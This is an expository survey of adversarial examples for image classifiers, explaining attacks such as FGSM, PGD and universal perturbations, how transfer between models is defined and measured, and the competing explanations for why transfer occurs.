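# Transfer of adversarial examples as a test of how a defended classifier generalises

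## Adversarial examples, transfer and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The standard case is a photograph with pixel changes that are too small for a person to notice but make an image-recognition network mislabel it. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, although Serban, Poll and Visser, in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), trace the general idea back to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters by editing the e-mails.

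The 2013 paper also reported that a fairly large share of the altered images fooled other networks, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on an entirely separate set of images. This is called transfer. An attacker who cannot look inside a system can exploit transfer by computing the attack on a stand-in network. Researchers also use transfer to compare networks and test defences. If an alteration computed on one network works on another, the two probably divide the classes in similar places, at least near that input. If a network built to resist attack withstands attacks computed on it directly but fails on attacks computed on another network, the direct attacks were probably too weak. Both inferences depend on how transfer was measured, and published figures use several inconsistent definitions.

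### Classifiers, budgets and attacks

A classifier is a function that maps an input $x$ (for an image, a long list of pixel values) to one label from a fixed set. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where that label changes. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier with parameters $\theta$ does on an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. The loss is near zero when the classifier is confident and right, and it grows as confidence shifts to wrong labels. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss, while an attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise the loss on that input.

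The attack has to stay within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change it may make, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The same change can have very different sizes in the two norms. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value move by about 3% of its range, and if all of them move that far, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 1.74. "ε = 0.5" is therefore meaningless unless the norm is given. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, with pixels running from 0 to 1, is enough to turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can beat guessing at that budget.

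The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel, and the attack moves every pixel the full ε in that direction. It is called a single-step attack because it computes only one gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, and a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the digits wrong. They explained the effect using a linear model. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels and the weights have average size $m$, the attack shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$ while the ℓ∞ budget stays the same, so invisible changes to thousands of pixels can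 add up to a large change in the score.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size α:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ is a projection that brings the result back inside the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, that means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. It is the usual multi-step attack, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence around it. Their objective is

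$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation δ that gives the highest loss for the current parameters. The outer minimum is training, which chooses parameters that keep even this highest loss low. Adversarial training approximates both steps by running an attack on each batch of training images and then training on the results. It produces the best-known kind of defended classifier, meaning a classifier trained or modified to resist adversarial examples.

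Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. An attack may miss the worst perturbation, so robust accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack) depends on the attack used, and accuracy in the worst case can be no higher. One CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They argued that PGD comes close to the worst case that gradients can find, because 100,000 restarts from random points around the same image ended at very similar losses. This is decent evidence, though it can't rule out a rare, much worse point.

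All the attacks so far are white-box attacks, computed with full access to the model under attack. An adaptive attack is also designed around the particular defence. A transfer attack is computed on one model, the source, and applied unchanged to another, the target.

### What carries over to what

Transfer can be tested between models, by giving the same altered input to a different network, or between inputs, by adding the same perturbation to other images and keeping the network fixed. A perturbation that works on many images is called a universal perturbation. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) treat both kinds of transfer as properties of a single direction in input space that can be harmful for many classifiers, many inputs or both.

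Transfer between checkpoints, which are copies of a network's parameters saved during training, also keeps the altered input fixed, but the source and target are the same network at different points in training. This is formally transfer between models, but the expected result is different. Transfer between two networks trained from separate random starts needs explaining because they have no common history. Two checkpoints a few passes through the data apart have nearly everything in common, so we expect transfer and need to explain any failure.

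### The transfer rate

Write $F$ for the source, $G$ for the target and $x^{adv}$ for the example computed on $F$. The transfer rate is a conditional probability:

$$P\left[\,G(x^{adv}) \neq y \;\middle|\; F(x) = G(x) = y,\; F(x^{adv}) \neq y\,\right]$$

The transfer rate is the fraction of inputs on which the attack also fools the target, among those that both models classify correctly and on which it fools the source. *LOTOS* (2024), a paper on training groups of networks that do not share weaknesses, uses this definition, as does Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*. An earlier paper on the same problem, *TRS* (2021), instead uses the joint probability that both models classify an input correctly and the attack fools both, so its denominator includes every input.

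Other papers measure transfer differently. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) takes images that both models classify correctly and counts the target's errors on the altered versions, whether or not the attack fooled the source. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), reports the target's error rate on all the altered images.

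In an invented test of 1,000 images, the source and target models both classify the same 900 correctly. The attack fools the source on 600 of those 900, and 300 of those 600 adversarial examples also fool the target. Of the 300 that don't fool the source, 30 fool the target. Of the remaining 100 images, which at least one model misclassified before the attack, the target mislabels 70 after it.

| Definition | Count | Result |
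|---|---|---|
| Conditional (*LOTOS*) | 300 of 600 | 50% |
| Target errors, all altered images (Wang and colleagues) | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| Target errors, both models right beforehand (*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*) | 330 of 900 | 37% |
| Joint (*TRS*) | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |

Suppose a stronger attack fools the source on all 900, and half of those examples transfer, as before. The conditional rate is still 50%, but the joint rate rises from 30% to 45%, even though an example that fools the source is no more likely to fool the target. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny objects that the joint rate mixes transfer with the accuracy of both models and the strength of the attack.

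The conditional rate has its own weakness, selection bias. A weak attack fools the source only on inputs already close to its decision boundary, and many of those will be close to the target's boundary too. A high rate on those few inputs is therefore poor evidence of how often the attack would transfer on others.

### Reading a source-by-target table

Transfer results usually come as a table with a row for each source model and a column for each target. The diagonal, where source and target are the same model, gives the white-box results. Each row shows how well one source's examples fool the different targets, and each column shows how easily one target is fooled by examples from the different sources. Goodfellow and colleagues reported enough error rates to fill a small table of this kind, for two networks on MNIST digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

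| Source | Target: undefended | Target: adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 40.9% | 17.9% |

In the right-hand column, examples computed on the undefended network were slightly more effective against the defended network (19.6%) than examples computed on the defended network itself (17.9%). An attacker with full access can also use the transferred examples, so a white-box attack that does worse than a transfer attack cannot be the best one available. Carlini and colleagues list this comparison among their routine checks. The gap here is under two percentage points, but it suggests that one gradient step on the defended network misses existing adversarial examples, which is characteristic of gradient masking.

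The bottom row shows why the definition matters. The defended network misclassified only 17.9% of the examples made on it, yet the undefended network misclassified 40.9% of them. At least 23 percentage points of the undefended network's error therefore come from examples that the defended network classified correctly. These are errors under attack, but they don't count as transfer in the strict sense. Given the published figures, the conditional rate for that cell could be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

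### Two linear classifiers

Linear classifiers are simple enough to solve exactly, and they show what determines a transfer figure. A linear classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, outputs the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. Its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the weight vector $w$. The most damaging ℓ2 attack on the source therefore moves the input a distance ε towards the source's boundary, along its weight vector $w_s$.

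Only part of that movement counts for the target. If θ is the angle between $w_s$ and the target's weight vector $w_t$, the input gets closer to the target's boundary by ε cos θ. An input that starts on the correct side at distance $d$ from that boundary ends up at $d - \varepsilon\cos\theta$, and the target's label flips when

$$\varepsilon \cos\theta > d$$

With ε = 1 and $d$ = 0.3, the cosine must exceed 0.3, so the angle must be below about 72.5 degrees. At 60 degrees the input lands 0.2 beyond the target's boundary. At 80 degrees it stops about 0.13 short, and crossing the boundary would take a budget of about 1.73. At 90 degrees no budget is enough. Charles and colleagues draw such a case: two linear classifiers separate the same points, but moving the points along the first one's weight vector changes none of the second one's labels.

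Transfer depends on the alignment of the two models (cos θ), the target's margin at that input ($d$) and the budget (ε), and a single transfer figure does not separate them. Suppose a defence leaves $d$ at 0.3 but turns the boundary so that the angle goes from 60 to 80 degrees. Transfer from this source now fails at ε = 1, but a white-box attack, which follows the target's own weight vector, still succeeds with any budget above 0.3. The defence has only made the target a poorer match for this one source. If it had instead moved the boundary out to a distance of 1.1, both attacks would have failed at ε = 1. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that a real defence that resists a given transfer attack may not be robust in general, because the attack's success depends on how similar the two models are.

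Neural networks have curved boundaries, but for small perturbations the same accounting holds approximately. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, replaced the loss by its linear approximation and found that an ℓ2 transfer attack raises the target's loss by

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x L_t\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $L_t$ is the target's loss and θ is now the angle between the two models' loss gradients at that input. The white-box attack gives the same expression without the cosine. Alignment is thus the fraction of the white-box damage that survives the trip, and the size of the target's gradient is a property of the target alone.

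Charles and colleagues proved that when a flat boundary can separate a set of points by class, each class has a direction that is adversarial for every linear classifier that separates them. This direction is the weight vector of the classifier with the widest margin, with its sign set by the class. However, their definition of an adversarial direction allows a step of any length, so the theorem does not guarantee that the classifiers share adversarial examples within small perturbations.

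### Controls

Transfer rates are comparable only when the attacks use equal perturbation budgets in the same norm. In *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023), many models reached a transfer score of 100% at 8/255, so the score cannot rank those models. Plotting success against perturbation size avoids this problem. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) bases its measure on such a curve, aiming to separate the usefulness of the source from the fragility of the target.

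A transfer rate has to exclude inputs that the target already misclassified. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with PGD examples from an undefended copy, it got 14.0% of the images wrong, compared with 12.7% under no attack, so the transfer attack added 1.3 points. The same correction probably matters in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues. It includes three attacks whose success rates on an undefended VGG-16 range from 36.5% to 57.9%, but an adversarially trained target has error rates of 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% under the same attacks. Because these error rates barely change with the attack, they look like the target's error rate under no attack.

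Random noise of the same size as the attack serves as a control, because some inputs would change label under any disturbance. In the linear example, a random direction among 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the target's weight vector, so noise of length 1 moves the input about 0.02 towards or away from a boundary 0.3 away. It should almost never flip the label. Real test sets contain many inputs that are much closer to a boundary. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that 9,615 images, about half of those used, changed label on at least one of the models tested after non-adversarial noise. The share for any single model would be smaller. A transfer rate can't show how much of the effect is due to the attack unless it is reported with the rate at which noise alone changes the label. Carlini and colleagues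 suggest trying 10,000 or more random draws per input, which is a much harder test for an attack to beat than a single draw.

Every transfer rate should be reported with the attack's success rate on its source model, because one can rise while the other falls. With ResNet-50 as the source and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, Wang and colleagues found that single-step FGSM fooled the source on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. Ten smaller steps of the same method fooled the source on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%, because the longer attack had overfitted to the source. A reader who saw only the 36.5% might conclude that VGG-16 was somewhat resistant, although the single-step attack fooled it on more than half the images.

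## Transfer between separately trained networks

Since 2013, researchers have measured how often separately trained networks share adversarial examples and have offered several explanations. Most involve decision boundaries that lie close together near real data, but researchers disagree about how much of the transfer this explains.

### The first measurements

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* measured transfer on MNIST digits. For each image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, the attack looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that produces that label:

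$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l,\;\; x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Szegedy and colleagues approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimiser. They measured perturbations by their root-mean-square (RMS) change per pixel. For a 784-pixel digit image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an RMS change of 0.06 is an ℓ2 length of about 1.7.

In one experiment they computed adversarial examples on each of six classifiers and tested them on the other five. The clearest figures are for two small networks that classified every image correctly before the attack. Examples from the larger network fooled the smaller one on 20.3% of images, and examples from the smaller fooled the larger on 6.6%. Gaussian noise with an RMS size of 0.1, larger than the distortion in either attack, fooled neither. One linear classifier, trained with a heavy penalty on large weights, misclassified 21.1%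 of the smaller network's adversarial examples, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images, so its result shows no sign of transfer.

Szegedy and colleagues had trained all six classifiers on the same images, which might explain the shared errors. They therefore split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C have the same layer sizes, while B has different ones. The table gives the target's error on altered test images, first with the smallest perturbation that fooled the source (about 0.06 RMS) and then with the same perturbation enlarged to 0.1.

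| Source → target | Training images | Smallest perturbation | Enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | Same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B → A | Same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| A → C | Different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| C → A | Different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| B → C | Different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C → B | Different halves | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

Each network misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images, so the smallest perturbations transferred weakly between networks trained on different halves, adding only 3 to 6 percentage points to the error rate. The enlarged perturbations are much more informative, because the smallest ones stop just past the source's boundary and fail if the target's boundary is a little further out. Going two-thirds further in the same direction often crossed both boundaries, while noise of the same size had almost no effect.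 The networks mostly shared the directions that cause misclassification, and much less often the exact points where the label changes.

### A common linear classifier

The 2013 paper suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but close to every image, as rational numbers are close to every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that such points could not explain transfer, because a second network would have to be wrong at exactly the same isolated points. As they moved an image along its FGSM direction, the network's scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε. On this view, a perturbation works on a second network if it is large enough and has a positive dot product with that network's loss gradient.

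Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that two networks have similar gradients because networks trained by ordinary methods all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, because otherwise it would not generalise to new data. Similar weights give different models similar adversarial directions and lead them to the same wrong label.

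"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the prediction that different classifiers tend to give an adversarial example the same wrong label. It used examples computed on a deep maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, and gave them to a linear softmax classifier and a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network is far from linear because it responds strongly only near stored templates. When both the maxout network and the softmax classifier were wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks.

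The difference between 84.6% and 54.3% supports the linear explanation, but even 54.3% is well above the 11% or so expected if each model's wrong answers fell evenly on the nine other digits. The RBF network also matched the softmax classifier's label 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that it too behaves partly linearly. A simpler explanation is possible, since a distorted 4 may look more like a 9 than a 0 to almost any classifier. Some of the agreement would then come from the digits and have little to do with linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour explains a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

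### Nearly perpendicular gradients

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested transfer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It used five existing networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 images that all five classified correctly. A single step along one network's gradient, with an RMS size of about 23 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, fooled each of the other networks on 75% to 93% of the images, compared with 14% to 33% for noise of the same size.

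The networks' gradients should then point in similar directions if the linear explanation is right. However, the average cosine between two networks' gradients was only 0.01 to 0.04, so they were almost perpendicular. In the linear approximation, a transfer attack with a cosine of 0.02 does 2% of the damage of a white-box attack of the same size. Liu and colleagues concluded that the linear explanation does not hold for ImageNet models.

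They also tried targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label. A multi-step attack of about the same size made the source network give the chosen label for every image, but the other networks gave that label for at most 4% of images. Attacks about a third larger reached only 5%. So nearly all the networks could misclassify an altered photograph without giving it the label the attacker chose.

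To see how this is possible, Liu and colleagues plotted the labels that each network gives on a flat slice through input space. They chose a photograph of an anemone fish and two perpendicular directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. Each point $(u, v)$ on the slice stands for the image

$$x + u\,\delta_1 + v\,\delta_2$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the two directions. For all five networks the correct label covered only a small area around the original photograph, and the edges of these areas nearly coincided. The edge was also closer along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, for every network and not only for VGG-16. Further out, the networks assigned different labels to the same points.

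An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the correct label's area. That area has a similar shape across networks, so an image that leaves it in one network usually leaves it in the others. A targeted attack has to reach the area of one particular label, and the networks arrange those areas differently. The slices also help to explain why single-step targeted attacks failed even on their source network. Each network assigned at most 21 of the 1,000 labels on the slice, so most target labels could not be reached there.

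VGG-16 also had a small hole of wrong labels inside the region it classified correctly. The other networks had no such hole, so an attack that finds it fools only VGG-16. This fits another result from Liu and colleagues. When they kept the RMS size of the perturbation below 1.6, the attack still fooled its source network on every image but fooled the other networks on at most 16%.

The gradient at the original photograph gives the slope there, but may reveal little about where the boundary lies some distance away. Liu and colleagues found that even a step backwards along the gradient, which at first makes the correct label more likely, reached the boundary sooner than a random step, because the gradient changes along the way. But these results come from slices through the surroundings of a single photograph, so they aren't enough to dismiss the linear account entirely. In 150,528 dimensions,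 the size of a standard ImageNet input, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so 0.02 is small but well above chance. A perturbation of RMS size 23 whose cosine with the target's own gradient is 0.02 moves the image about 0.5 along that gradient. White-box attacks of size 1.2 to 1.6 fooled every image, and those were not the smallest possible. The linear part may therefore account for a substantial share of the effect.

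Targeted attacks also transferred in some cases. When Liu and colleagues attacked four networks jointly, with a somewhat larger perturbation, the fifth gave the chosen label on 11% to 46% of images, depending on which network they held out. In a slice along one of these joint perturbations, the held-out network also had an area with the chosen label, smaller than the others' but with nearly the same centre. The networks share some regions where they give the same wrong label, but an attack on a single network does not select for the shared ones.

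### Counting the shared directions

If two networks' gradients are nearly perpendicular and each one's attack works on the other, then each network must have many harmful directions. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to count these directions in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* by looking for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations $r_1, \dots, r_k$ as possible, each with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε and each raising the linear approximation of the loss by at least γ.

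Let $g$ be the loss gradient in $d$ dimensions, and suppose every $r_i$ has length at most 1 and satisfies $g \cdot r_i \geq \alpha \|g\|_2$, with α between 0 and 1. A short lemma shows that the largest possible value of $k$ is then the smaller of $d$ and $1/\alpha^2$ rounded down to a whole number.

The upper limit follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared components of $g$ along perpendicular directions add up to at most $\|g\|_2^2$, so if each is at least $\alpha^2\|g\|_2^2$, there can be at most $1/\alpha^2$ of them. This limit can be reached by rotating the coordinate axes until $g$ makes the same angle with $k$ of them, so that each of those axes has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the gradient. For 25 directions the cosine is 0.2, or an angle of about 78 degrees. Harmful directions can therefore be perpendicular to each other and at a large angle to the gradient, provided that the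 budget is large enough.

An attack that has to raise the loss by γ within the budget ε should use $\alpha = \gamma / (\varepsilon \|g\|_2)$. (The paper prints this ratio upside down.) The number of directions therefore grows with the square of the budget and falls with the square of the loss increase needed for a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues did not know the increase needed for each image, so they tried several values of γ and kept the one that gave the most perturbations that changed the label.

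On MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 5, a search found an average of 44.28 perpendicular adversarial directions per image on a small fully connected network (the source), and 24.87 of these also fooled a deeper network (the target). For the most vulnerable images, it found more than 200 directions on the source. Random mixtures of these directions, scaled to length 5, fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%, so the adversarial directions span a connected region rather than being isolated.

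The paper's estimate of about 25 shared dimensions comes from this measurement, which used one pair of small networks at one budget. For a pair of convolutional networks, which are more common for images, the same method found 15.18 directions on the source and only 2.24 that transferred. The budget was also generous, about three times the length of the smallest perturbations in the 2013 experiments. By the lemma, halving it should leave roughly a quarter as many directions. The measurement is good evidence that harmful directions are plentiful and partly shared, but the figure of 25 does not apply to neural networks in general, or even to all networks trained on MNIST.

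### Measuring the gap between boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart two models' boundaries lie. From each test image, they moved along a straight line in small steps until the source's label changed, then found where the target's label changed on the same line. They used three directions: towards an adversarial example, the nearest test image of another class, and a random input that the source puts in another class. The models were a logistic regression, a support vector machine (another classifier that is usually linear) and a neural network.

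For most pairs of models, and in all three kinds of direction, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to either of them. The similarity in harmless directions is more surprising, since no attack had selected those directions. Between two neural networks, the average distance to the source's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the target's boundary was on average another 0.32 away. A perturbation of length 5 goes well past both. The gaps in adversarial directions were much larger when the support vector machine was the source, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to how their implementation handles more than two classes.

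They then replaced the target with an adversarially trained network. The average gap rose from 0.32 to 0.63, so an attack from the undefended source still needed a perturbation of only about 2.3 on average. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the defence had barely moved the boundary and worked mainly by gradient masking, where a model's gradients no longer point towards its adversarial examples, although these still exist. This conclusion covers only one early adversarially trained network on MNIST, and an average can hide individual images where the boundary moved a lot.

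### When transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues showed that two accurate but fragile models share adversarial examples under some conditions, but not always.

For the positive case, they derived the perturbation from the data alone, without a source model. In a task of telling 3s from 7s, they moved each digit an ℓ2 distance of 4 towards the wrong class, along the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic classifier, and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. A convolutional network lost less accuracy, falling from 99.9% to 76%. They proved that such a shift causes errors whenever a model's internal features roughly preserve the direction between the class averages and its final layer makes enough use of that direction.

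The counterexample alters the same digits so that two central pixels have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of the two pixels then identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic classifier can compute this product, but a linear one cannot, so it still relies on the digit's shape. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two classifiers. Afterwards, ordinary gradient attacks still found small adversarial perturbations for the linear classifier, and changing the signs of the central pixels still fooled the quadratic one, but neither kind of perturbation transferred. To fool both classifiers, an attacker had to add the two perturbations together.

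The counterexample is artificial, but it shows that adversarial examples don't automatically transfer between models just because the models are fragile. It suggests that models share adversarial examples when they rely on the same patterns in the data. Later work developed this idea into the theory of non-robust features. In *Meet You Halfway*, BenShmuel (2022) reaches a similar condition by different reasoning. He argues that training on a natural dataset leads every network towards one dominant solution, and that transfer should fail on symmetrical datasets, which allow several equally good solutions. His argument depends on the assumption that natural datasets lack such symmetry.

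### Predicting how well an attack will transfer

The linear approximation already contains two quantities that should predict transfer: the size of the target's loss gradient and its alignment with the source's. Demontis and colleagues added a property of the source alone, the variability of its loss. Suppose that someone retrains the source on many different samples of data. If the loss at a given input changes a lot from one sample to the next, then the attack is climbing a surface that owes much to chance, and the peak it finds may not exist on the target. They measured this as the variance of the loss over training sets $D$:

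$$V(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[L^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_D\left[L\right]^2$$

They tested these ideas on handwritten 8s and 9s, training the source and target classifiers on separate sets of 5,900 images, and repeated the experiments ten times. They used several families of classifier, including linear models, small neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees. In each family they compared a simple version, limited by strong regularisation, with a more complex one.

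In every model family that could be attacked using gradients, the simple version had smaller loss gradients and was harder to fool. Attacks computed on simple models also transferred better on average, while models with more variable losses made worse sources. Both differences were statistically significant within each family. Training the source models on a fifth of the data made little difference. Attacks on Android malware detectors gave broadly the same results, so the pattern is not limited to images.

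The results for gradient alignment also matched the formula. Pairs of models with higher cosines had more similar perturbations, and the target's error under the transfer attack was closer to its error under a white-box attack. In the ImageNet results, however, transfer was strong even with cosines near zero. The most likely reason for the difference is that the linear approximation is much better for small models with two classes than for deep networks attacked with large perturbations. Gradient size is also a limited predictor, because it can be compared only within one family of models. One logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all the models but was not the most vulnerable.

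Attacks can transfer well for a trivial reason, as they did with random forests. Attacks from most other models fooled the forests with small changes to the digits. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that told an 8 from a 9 by whether a single pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack alters nearly every pixel, so it will probably cross a similar threshold on every path through the tree, whether or not the tree has learned anything in common with the source model. The forests were much more robust on the malware detection task, where the attacks changed only a few features.

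*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports a related effect within a single trained network. Adversarial examples transfer badly when the source's loss is jagged around the input, and averaging the gradient over nearby points before each step improves transfer by smoothing the loss. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) finds that adversarial training also makes a source smoother, but makes its gradients less aligned with those of other models. When the perturbations used in training are small, the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of alignment and the examples transfer better, but when they are large, the loss of alignment outweighs the gain.

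### Are similar boundaries enough?

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* also objects to explaining transfer by similar boundaries, because similarity is symmetric and transfer is not. In the 2013 experiment, the smallest perturbations from network A fooled B on 26.2% of images, and those from B fooled A on 6.25%. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues' multi-step attack fooled GoogLeNet on 89% of images when computed on ResNet-152, and ResNet-152 on 61% when computed on GoogLeNet. The gap between targeted and untargeted transfer seems to be a second problem for this explanation, since models with the same boundaries should give the same labels.

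Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, reply that for any single example, only the models' decision boundaries determine whether it transfers. An adversarial example $x'$ fools the source model because a boundary of the source separates it from the original $x$. It transfers exactly when a boundary of the target separates the same two points.

This is correct, but it nearly restates what a wrong label is. It does show why asymmetric transfer is consistent with the boundary account. Suppose that along some line A's boundary is at distance 1 from the image and B's is at distance 2. An attack on A that stops at 1.1 does not fool B, while an attack on B that stops at 2.1 also fools A, although the gap between the boundaries is 1 in both cases. If distance alone explained the asymmetry, larger perturbations would remove it. They did for networks A and B in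 the 2013 experiment, where the figures became 98% and 96%. But between B and C, which were trained on different images, the asymmetry grew, with 50% one way and 22% the other, so the direction of the perturbation must matter there as well as the distance.

Whether a given example transfers depends on the networks' decision boundaries, but the source's loss surface affects which examples an attack finds. A jagged or highly variable loss leads the attack to examples that fool only the source. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, because Katzir and Elovici explain whether one fixed example transfers, while their opponents explain how often an attack's examples transfer on average. For targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues' slices had already shown that networks can have similar boundaries around the correct label but assign different labels beyond them.

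Katzir and Elovici then asked whether an attacker could predict if a particular example would fool a target. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST as the source and 100 targets that differed from it only in their random starting weights. For each of 1,000 images, they computed 100 adversarial examples. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets. This rate depended far more on the image than on which of its 100 perturbations was used, as one would expect if some images lie closer to every network's boundary. On CIFAR-10, with larger networks, an example fooled 36% of the targets on average.

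Katzir and Elovici also computed matching CIFAR-10 attacks on two source networks that differed only in their starting weights. The two attacks had the same outcome on a target 80% of the time, mostly because both failed. When examples that fooled no target were left out, agreement fell to 27%. An attacker who tests an image on their own network, even one with the target's architecture and training data, would therefore learn little about whether that image will fool the target. Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is not much of a threat where a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker, as for someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport.

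Their choice of attack probably makes transfer look less reliable than it is. The attack moves along the source's boundary and returns examples right beside it, and the 2013 experiment had already shown that such examples transfer poorly unless their perturbations are enlarged. The same examples fooled random forests 74% of the time on average, though the brittle thresholds that Demontis and colleagues found may account for much of that. An attacker who can use larger perturbations and several source networks is more likely to succeed. Liu and colleagues submitted their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. They judged its labels irrelevant for 57% of the images computed on VGG-16 alone and 76% of those computed on four networks jointly.

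## One perturbation that works on many images

Researchers can use universal perturbations to test transfer between images instead of between networks. Such a perturbation can't rely on the details of any one image, so it succeeds only if the network is weak in similar directions around very different inputs. Comparing it with attacks fitted to each image helps show whether a defended classifier's remaining weaknesses are shared across inputs or particular to each one.

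### Computing a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single vector $v$ that meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad P\left[\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label the network gives to image $x$, and δ is the share of images on which $v$ may fail. The algorithm builds $v$ up from a set of training images:

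1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Add the current $v$ to the next image. If the label changes, go on to the image after it.
3. If the label stays the same, find the shortest extra perturbation that carries the altered image to the decision boundary, and add it to $v$.
4. If $v$ now exceeds the budget, project it back inside.
5. After the last image, count how many training images $v$ fools. Stop if the share has reached $1-\delta$, and otherwise make another pass.

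A step that helps with one image can undo progress on another, and the algorithm is not guaranteed to finish, but it worked well in practice. With 10,000 ImageNet training images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the perturbations changed the label of 78% to 94% of 50,000 unseen images, depending on which of six networks was the target. The rates on the training images were at most two percentage points higher, so the perturbations had hardly overfitted. A perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, still changed GoogLeNet's label on more than 30% of unseen images.

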